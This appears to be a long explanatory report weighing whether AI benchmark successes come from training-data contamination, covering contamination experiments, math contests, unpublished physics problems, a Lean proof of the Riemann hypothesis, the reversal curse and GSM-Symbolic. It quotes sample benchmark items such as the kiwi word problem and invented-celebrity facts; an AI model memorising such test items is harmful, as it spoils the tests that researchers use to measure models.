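| Extra training material | Score before | Half used in training | Other half | Related test, before and after |
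|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, most heavily reworded copies | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased copies | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

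The MuSR results are the clearest case of shallow generalization. Olmo 3 improved by over 20 points on mysteries it had not trained on, so it wasn't just recalling answers, but it hardly improved on another set of detective stories. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on exact copies of MBPP exercises helped mainly with those same exercises. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on a separate programming test by almost 12 points, which looks more like learning to program. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of school science questions, so its stable score is little evidence of whether the model had become better at logic puzzles in general.

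Schaeffer's models couldn't transfer a memorized solution to a reworded problem, yet Olmo 3 learned from reworded mysteries. Olmo 3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest of those models. It could also solve about two thirds of the mysteries before the extra training, so it had some ability to build on.

The amount of copied material in that experiment was unrealistically high. The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on 10,000 items, of which 500 were reworded MuSR mysteries. It scored 66.4% on the mysteries with reworded copies in the training data and 54.4% on the rest, compared with 50.0% overall for a version trained only on clean items. When they repeated this with Qwen3, the contaminated version again did much better on the mysteries with copies, but slightly worse than the clean version on the others. A small share of reworded copies can therefore inflate scores on the matching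 questions, but it's unclear whether it also helps with the rest of a test. The researchers based the 5% share on how often copies of MBPP exercises turned up, so it may not be realistic for murder mysteries.

Many of the copies in Olmo 3's data may not be leaks in the ordinary sense, because different people can independently write the same beginner's exercise. A model that has learned from many versions of it may be able to do what programmers commonly need. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that improvements in test scores partly reflect shallow generalization. They do not conclude that the improvements are illusory, and they warn readers not to treat their work as a debunking of language models. They also warn against assuming that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could examine it only because its developers were unusually open.

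### The Erdős problems that already had answers

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil's post was soon deleted, and OpenAI staff who had shared the claim apologized.

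Bloom described a literature search rather than recall from training data, so this wasn't contamination in the strict sense. It still undermined Weil's claim much as contamination would have, because the solutions were other people's work. But GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom, who maintained the list, had missed, and he called its ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough".

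Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". That conclusion goes too far. The correction removed the evidence that GPT-5 could solve the ten problems, but it didn't show that GPT-5 would have failed without the published answers it found.

Deciding whether a solution is new can also be difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on Terence Tao's discussion of contamination, describe a range of cases. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can count as legitimate mathematical research. The ten problems of October 2025 belong at the first end, but some of the other Erdős problems that AI solved later had no published answer. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős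 Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) was describing answers to Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

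## When contamination did not explain the success

If a model succeeds only because answers leaked into its training data, its scores should fall sharply on new tests, and it should never give a correct answer that nobody had already written down. GPT-4's results on recent Codeforces problems came close to this pattern in 2023, but since 2025 the best models' results have repeatedly contradicted it.

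### Contest problems newer than the models

Mathematics contests produce new problems every year, and their organizers check that the problems are original. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems, mostly from contests held in 2025. They ran existing models within days of each contest and added newer models as companies released them.

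They did find strong signs of contamination in an older contest, the 2024 AIME, which is a qualifying exam for the US olympiad. They estimated how well each model should have done in 2024 from its score on the 2025 exam, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models beat the estimate by 10% to 20%, and one beat it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest. For most models, then, leaks had inflated the AIME scores but did not fully explain them.

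GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four of the 2025 contests. It scored 95% on the AIME and 88% on the HMMT, while the top 1% of human contestants scored about 84% and 67%. OpenAI released GPT-5 after these contests, so it may have seen the problems in training. Models released before HMMT 2025 avoid this difficulty. Those from before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored under 10% on that contest. Scores rose sharply with reasoning models such as o1, which write out long working before they answer. The problems were as new to o1 as to GPT-4o, so earlier exposure to them can't explain the improvement.

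Problems in a new contest can resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the matches did not affect the overall results.

Models at first did much worse on contests that require full proofs. In March 2025 several of the same researchers had judges grade models' proofs for that year's US olympiad, and nearly all the models scored below 5%. Some models drew a box around a whole proof as if it were a final answer, or assumed that every answer had to be a number. Reasoning models were doing well on equally new contests that asked only for final answers, so the low scores had more to do with writing proofs than with the age of the problems. A critic could have mistaken them for the collapse expected if the models had relied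 on memorization.

Scores on proofs had improved by the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Balunovic and colleagues had each of six publicly available models write 32 proofs per problem and choose its best one in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the olympiad, scored 13. One judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament, so the results reflect what the models can do with 32 tries rather than one. That month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

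### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

Contest problems are hard, but their writers design them to have neat solutions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research calculations whose answers had never been published. The physicists sometimes took problems from their private notes, but more often they changed a calculation in one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

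With access to the web and a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the solution depended partly on a play on the question's terms. Each model took the test only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

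The graders had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, the graders could see that Astra's answers were right. This is unusually good evidence against recall, because a model that had memorized a leaked solution would have repeated the error in it.

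Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out leaks, since some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving their problems. Such a leak could explain why a model agreed with a physicist's solution, but not why it correctly disagreed with one.

Memory did help the models in another way. Without web access, Astra and Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems, although many problems require detailed formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. But knowing a formula is different from knowing the answer. For example, one problem takes a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the result in four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas, which gave the wrong answer. Astra solved the problem, so it must have adapted the formulas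 to four dimensions.

The problems require known techniques and little originality. Success on them can't come from recalling the answers, but a critic could still say that Astra succeeds only on calculations close to published ones.

### A proof that nobody had written

That criticism is harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

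Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption.

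Claude cannot have recalled this proof from its training data, because no proof existed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a 940-page manuscript on a different approach, but by Masullo's own account it was far from ready. Even if Claude had seen the manuscript, it could not have supplied the finished argument.

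For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so no one picked it out after the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that people could reasonably wonder whether earlier successes, by contrast, were just the famous problems that happened to be easier for AI.

### What Alpöge contributed

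With recall excluded, the main rival explanation is that the important ideas came from Alpöge. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two very different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and he was especially struck by Claude's suggestion that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X.

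Alpöge also said he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it. He can't have dictated the parts he did not yet understand, so his guidance does not explain the whole success, though it may still have been essential.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have produced it alone. The proof shows what Claude and an exceptional mathematician could do together, but it can't show that Claude would have failed without him or with a less gifted partner.

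An earlier attempt gives Marcus some support. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and had instead improved a result about what share of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic described the new result as an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that did not work and had delegated checking to 60 other copies of itself. By Anthropic's account, the people involved did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the hypothesis.

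Claude therefore failed to prove the hypothesis with almost no guidance and succeeded three months later with a great deal of it. The attempts also differed in other ways. For example, Mowshowitz says the timeline of the successful attempt begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The August attempt supports Marcus on the Riemann hypothesis, but it counts against the broader idea that AI finds new mathematics only when an expert guides it.

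Marcus also points out that the proof relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Most other fields have nothing comparable, so the proof is much weaker evidence about what Claude can do in medicine or business.

### Leaks that models forget

Blaming a leak for a high score also assumes that the leak raised the score, and leaks do not always do so. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice tests into the training text between 4 and 144 times. They compared the models' results on those questions with results on 10,000 held-back questions. They also further trained OLMo-7B, a larger model whose developers had published its data.

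The effect depended heavily on how much other text a model was trained on. An influential rule of thumb, named after a model called Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens, or chunks of text, per model parameter.

| Model | Training | Copies of each question | Gain from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 774 million parameters | 20 tokens per parameter | 4 | About 15 points |
| 124 million parameters | 40 tokens per parameter | 12 | 18 points |
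| 124 million parameters | 300 tokens per parameter | 12 | Within the margin of error |
| OLMo-7B | Just after the leak | 4 | 17 points |
| OLMo-7B | After a further 13% of its remaining training | 4 | About 2 points |

In another experiment, they inserted the questions only during an early part of training. Once the model had trained on enough new text, about five times the Chinchilla amount, it no longer had an advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. Developers now often exceed that amount. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

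Forgetting happens because each training step changes the model's parameters slightly, and later changes can undo earlier ones. The standard training method also includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the decay, then the share of an early change that survives n further steps of weight decay is:

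(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

If the learning rate η is 0.0003 and the weight decay λ is 0.1, for example, each step preserves 99.997% of the change, but only about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The learning rate varies in real training, so each step has its own factor, and the calculation multiplies these factors together. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot leaked questions faster than weight decay alone would imply. They estimate that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten text from the start of training.

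These findings seem to conflict with experiments in which leaks raised scores greatly. *The Contamination Paradox* offers a simple way to reconcile them. A model memorizes a test if it has enough capacity (parameters) and enough incentive, meaning that memorizing the test noticeably reduces its errors on the training text as a whole. The incentive depends on the "dose", the leaked material's share of the training text. That would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found that their planted copies of MATH mattered less once fresh text had diluted them.

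Leaked test questions can still affect a model's score despite dilution by other training text. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread throughout training, as copies of a famous riddle or popular contest problem would be. Models also have little time to forget material from the last stage of training, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data. Anyone who finds a test question in a model's training data therefore still has to check when and how often the model saw it, and how much other text was in the data.

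### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery whose originality is still disputed. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

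Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If that is correct, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents through either route. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, and the reply doesn't address Mestre's suspicion about human guidance.

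If only a few undiscovered systems of this kind stand out in the databases, two competent searches would probably find the same one. The match would be more surprising, and a shared source more likely, if there were thousands. The agents' instructions and search logs would be better evidence than the match itself, because they could show whether a person pointed the agents towards this system and what first led them to it.

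Even if the Copenhagen team found the system first, Claude may have found it independently, as two scientists sometimes make the same discovery. If so, Mestre's objection would affect who deserves the credit, but not what Claude can do.

### When "something similar" can explain anything

A critic could correctly point out that, in a loose sense, every success described here had something similar behind it in the training data. The physics problems build on published papers, and the Riemann proof uses many published theorems and derives from an older argument about a related problem. But people also build on earlier work. One of the physicists spent about a day adapting a calculation from his own earlier paper to write the black hole problem, and nobody would call his answer contaminated.

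The contamination explanation is testable only if it specifies how similar the training text must be and what the model should then be unable to do. Spiesberger and colleagues specified both when they studied reworded test questions. Their search could find no matches, as happened with the MuSR murder mysteries, and improvement on a related test could count against shallow generalization, as it did for the reworded programming exercises.

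The vague version makes no such predictions. If similar training text made a model just as likely to solve a fresh problem as a general method would have, neither success nor failure on that problem would favour one explanation over the other, so a critic who dismissed a success on these grounds could not consistently cite a failure as evidence that the model lacked a general method.

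## What the reversal curse showed

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, September 2023) showed that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to answer questions that start from B and ask for A. For example, a model might learn from its training text that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, yet be unable to answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Such questions are so simple that the failure was hard to blame on confusing wording. Some commentators took the failure as evidence of a much wider inability.

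### Invented celebrities

The researchers needed facts that no model had been trained on, so they had GPT-4 make up people and descriptions. In one set of 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another set of 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They paraphrased each fact 30 times without changing the order, gave GPT-3 extra training on the paraphrases, and then asked it questions in new wording. The training also included other facts in both orders, in case GPT-3 needed examples to learn that such facts are reversible.

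The table shows the accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3. For the last column, the researchers put each fact in the prompt, after three solved examples, instead of in the training data.

| Order of the fact | Question in the same order | Reversed question | Reversed question, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

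The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, because an exact match is harder to achieve for a description than for a name.

A model can learn something without producing it as its first answer, so the researchers also checked whether the correct name was at least more probable than a random one. They gave GPT-3 the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. The random name was slightly more probable on average in 11 of 12 training runs, and the difference was not statistically significant in any run.

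The result was the same with larger models, different training settings and a second model family, Llama. It was also the same when the researchers trained the smallest GPT-3 on a larger set of 40,000 documents. They had also controlled for most of the auxiliary factors that could make a model fail despite having the ability. GPT-3 answered questions about the description-first facts almost perfectly in the trained order, so it had learned those facts and could handle the format.

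### Tom Cruise's mother

The researchers also tested real facts. GPT-4 correctly identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. When the researchers asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for the child of each parent in those pairs, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success.

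Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment "somewhat tentative". They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they could not tell which facts it had seen in only one order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could have made it decline some questions about celebrities' parents. Llama models without such training showed a similar gap, so that training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

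The way the researchers chose the pairs also widened the gap. They kept a pair only if GPT-4 had already named the parent, which excluded any pair that GPT-4 could recall only from the parent's name.

### Order or meaning

The result can be read in at least three ways. The narrowest reading is that a model trained on a fact in one order can retrieve it only in that order. A broader one is that the model doesn't understand identity, and so can't infer "B is A" from "A is B". The broadest is that language models have a fundamental limit that will keep them from reasoning reliably.

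The experiments with invented celebrities strongly support one-way retrieval. They also count against a failure to understand identity, because every version of GPT-3 reversed at least 96% of the facts when those facts were in the prompt. The researchers first called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction", in an abstract reproduced in their LessWrong post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* (2023). A later abstract left out that phrase and added that models can deduce the reverse of a fact when it is in the prompt. The paper's introduction still describes a failure of deduction, but places it in the training process.

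Reversing a fact in the prompt is an easy test, because a model could pass by copying the right words. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a better way to separate word order from meaning, by training small models from scratch on text about invented families. If the text says only that A is the father of B, a model must have learned how "father" and "son" are related to answer "Who is the son of A?", but it can still go from A to B, as the text did. To answer "Who is the father of B?", it needs only the relation stated in the text, but it has to go from B to A.

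With a suitable amount of training, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions like the one about the son, which should have been harder if they had failed to understand the relation. They did far worse on questions that reversed the order. For people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. These were small models trained on template sentences, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether word order also explains reversal failures in models trained on ordinary text.

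### How commentators used the result

Marcus praised the research in a September 2023 blog post and drew conclusions about language models in general. He asked how anyone could say that human-level AI was close when a model trained on so many symmetrical relationships still failed on such a basic one. He connected the result to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that human thought is systematic, and concluded that the field needed new ideas.

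He also complained that people are impressed by neural networks' successes and give their failures far too little weight. He pointed out that in mathematics, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 may count in favour of the claim that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 disproves it.

The comparison holds for universal claims, such as the claim that a language model can use whatever it has learned in any logically equivalent form. The reversal curse doesn't refute the more modest claim that models can reason about some things. Marcus knew that GPT-4 could reverse a fact in the prompt, because Owain Evans, who led the research, had told him. He replied that users shouldn't have to ask in a special way to get the answer. That is a reasonable complaint about a product, but GPT-4's ability to reverse facts in the prompt greatly weakens the idea that it can't understand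 identity.

Press accounts varied. The Decoder reported that models can solve the task when the fact is in the prompt. The Ben's Bites newsletter item *LLM suffer from the Reversal Curse* called the result a serious failure in models presented as reasoning engines.

Some readers of the LessWrong post objected that "A is B" often can't be reversed, since "the apple is red" does not mean that red is the apple. This is a good objection to the slogan, but it doesn't apply to the main experiment, in which each description was meant to fit only one person. One reader would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models, because he thought they stored facts as abstract associations that they could express in many ways, but Neel Nanda, who studies how language models work internally, found the result unsurprising.

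### Why recall runs one way

Nanda compared a model's memory for such facts to a look-up table. When the model reads "Cruise" just after "Tom", some of its internal units respond and make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely to come next. Going from the mother's name to the son's would require a second entry, with different units that respond to her name, and the first entry does not create it.

The training method explains why the second entry is missing. Most language models predict each word only from the words before it, so a sentence with Alice before Bob trains the model to predict Bob from Alice, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to attribute the curse partly to this training objective.

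Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that the reversal curse happens in a simplified one-layer model. After training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts, the model gives every possible wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife, so it can only guess. It fails even though the inverse relation is built in from the start, with "wife" represented as the exact opposite of "husband".

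A toy example with one couple shows the idea. It leaves out the words "husband" and "wife", which the proof includes. Suppose the model stores four numbers: *p* for the link from Alice to Alice, *q* from Alice to Bob, *r* from Bob to Alice, and *s* from Bob to Bob. Training tends towards the solution with the smallest "nuclear norm", a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple patterns. For four numbers, this is:

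√(p² + q² + r² + s² + 2|ps − qr|)

Training on the husband fact alone requires only *q* = 1, which gives a norm of 1 when the other numbers are 0. Setting *r* to 1 as well would raise the norm to 2, so the link from Bob to Alice stays at 0.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is an "identity bridge", a set of extra training sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In the toy example, these sentences require *p* = 1 and *s* = 1. The norm is then about 2.24 if *r* is 0 and 2 if *r* is 1, so the simplest solution includes the missing link. Ma and colleagues proved that these sentences are enough for the one-layer model to reverse facts correctly, even though no training sentence goes from Bob to Alice.

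The remedy worked less well in practice. Ma and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Plain identity sentences did not help, so they used questions such as "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice". The model then answered about half of the reversed questions, up from almost none. It reached nearly 100% when the names were single tokens, such as "34", but only 10% when they were three tokens long. It also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob.

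In a 2025 account that Ma and colleagues mention, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun attribute the reversal curse to models' inconsistent and entangled representations of the people and things in a fact. As a result, a model may fail to connect Bob as the answer to one question with Bob as the subject of another. This resembles the "binding problem" in neuroscience, the puzzle of how the brain combines separate pieces of information into one object. The account is compatible with the proof, in which training strengthens the link to Bob as an answer without affecting what the model does when Bob appears in a question.

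### Remedies and separate entries

The most direct remedy is to train the model on its text backwards as well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the order of the words but kept names intact, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" did not become "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". On a task with invented symbols, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 100%. Given all the details in an invented biography, a model trained this way named the person 99% of the time, compared with 0% after ordinary training. Given only the birth date, it still failed almost every time.

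The gains on real celebrities were small. A 1.4-billion-parameter model named the celebrity when given the parent 3.6% of the time on its first try, compared with 0.9% for a model with the same amount of ordinary training. The ordinary model named the parent when given the celebrity only 1.6% of the time, so it had probably learned few of these facts in either direction.

Masked diffusion models, a different kind of language model, learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. They suffer much less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this training doesn't fully explain why, because learning to fill the blank in "___ is Knowledge" with "Power" is not the same as learning to fill the blank in "Knowledge is ___".

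In their simplified model, the word B adds αY to the score of A as the missing word, where Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A and α is the model's attention to B. The positions of the two words affect α but not Y. Training on the first sentence increases Y, and the model can then use the same link for the second, provided B still gets enough attention. Jeon and colleagues found signs of this mechanism in two large diffusion models, though their proof covers only one layer.

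A model that answers in both directions might still not store a fact as a single idea. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words and tested them on several sets of reversible facts. On Berglund's invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 45.0%, while models trained the ordinary way answered almost none. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, so the models had to practise predicting that name from the rest of the fact.

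Inside the models, a fact and its reverse seemed to be stored separately. Their representations were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent relationship between them. They looked only for simple linear relationships, so a more complicated one could exist. If the two are separate, these remedies fix the behaviour by teaching the model a second link, and the model still doesn't deduce one direction from the other. This may not matter to a user who only wants the answer.

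### Newer models and multiple-choice questions

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first checked which facts each model had stored by giving it the original passage up to the missing answer. They then asked about those facts without the passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it. When GPT-5 could think before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

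The gap was therefore much smaller than in the invented-celebrity experiments, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The internet probably states many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so GPT-5 may have learned both directions separately. Calderon and colleagues' results show how much the problem affects questions about real facts, but not whether GPT-5 would learn to reverse a fact it had seen in only one order.

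On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. An earlier experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on Berglund's invented celebrities. After learning facts with the name first, the models could almost never supply the name when given the description, but they chose the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time.

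However, models trained on facts with the description first did little better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, though they could still answer open questions about the same facts in the trained order. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name. A model trained with the name first can go through the four names and recall what each person did, using only one-way recall, but a model trained with the description first can't recall anything from the names.

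Success on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a model stores a fact in both directions, but good evidence against a failure to understand identity. To choose the right name, the model has to recognize that a fact it learned as "Daphne Barrington is the director" answers a question about who the director is.

### One-way recall in people

Berglund and colleagues begin their paper by saying that a person who learns that Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. They didn't test this claim, but they discuss research showing that people find it harder to recall sequences backwards than forwards. Some psychologists think forward and backward recall rely on different mechanisms. Non-human primates often fail to reverse an order they have learned.

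Most of this research concerns memory for sequences such as lists of letters, which are not much like facts about a film director. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as GPT-3's inability to reverse any of the facts. One reader of their LessWrong post predicted that people would show a similar gap on the celebrity questions, because they remember the information by the celebrity's name and not the parent's. A proper test would ask one group for Tom Cruise's mother and another for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, since anyone who had just heard the first question could guess the answer to the second. A closer comparison with GPT-3 would teach people the 30 invented facts in one order and then ask about them in the other.

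Calderon and colleagues compare GPT-5's lapses to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, because extra thinking often recovers the answer. They present this as a parallel in behaviour and do not claim that models remember as people do. Marcus rejects such comparisons altogether. He would not accept a calculator that was slower and less accurate on long numbers just because people are. That is a sensible standard for a tool, but the human comparison is still relevant to the argument that a mind capable of reasoning could not have this weakness.

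### What the failure is evidence of

GPT-3's near-zero scores on the invented celebrities are overwhelming evidence of one-way recall. Such scores would have been very unlikely if training had stored the facts in both directions, but they are what one-way recall predicts. Later proofs and experiments explain how one-way recall arises.

The same scores are only weak evidence about reasoning. A model that can't retrieve a fact when given B has nothing to reason from, so it will fail the reversed question whether or not it understands identity. Failure is therefore almost as likely for a model that can reason as for one that can't. GPT-5 still recalled facts less well in reverse but did very well on the 2025 mathematics contests, so a model can have this weakness and still solve hard problems.

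"Fundamental limit" is a fair description of the problem when a model is trained from left to right on facts that appear in only one order. It is too strong for neural networks in general, since models that learn to fill in hidden words can largely avoid the problem. The practical risk is greatest for obscure facts, which may appear only once in a model's training text. If a model can't answer a question about an unfamiliar name, that doesn't show it lacks the fact, and asking about the better-known person instead may produce it.

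## What altered mathematics problems and growing puzzles showed

GPT-3 failed on reversed questions about invented celebrities because it could not retrieve the facts. Retrieval failure can't explain errors on questions that contain everything the solver needs. Researchers at Apple published two papers about such errors, in October 2024 and June 2025. In the first, language models did worse on school mathematics problems after small changes. In the second, models built for reasoning could not solve longer versions of simple puzzles. Many readers took these results as proof that language models do not reason, while critics blamed the tests.

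### A hundred problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public test of grade-school word problems, into templates. In one problem, a set of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the solver has to find the number of bouncy balls. Each template keeps the story but varies the names and numbers. The researchers generated 50 variants of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them. Every prompt included eight solved examples and told the model to work step by step.

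They also made some of the problems longer. In one, the solver has to find the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the second also adds a discount on bills over $10.

In a separate test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the size of the kiwis does not change the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

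The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original problems | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
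| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. They pointed out that the altered problems take the same steps to solve as the originals, so a solver who understood a problem should do equally well on both versions.

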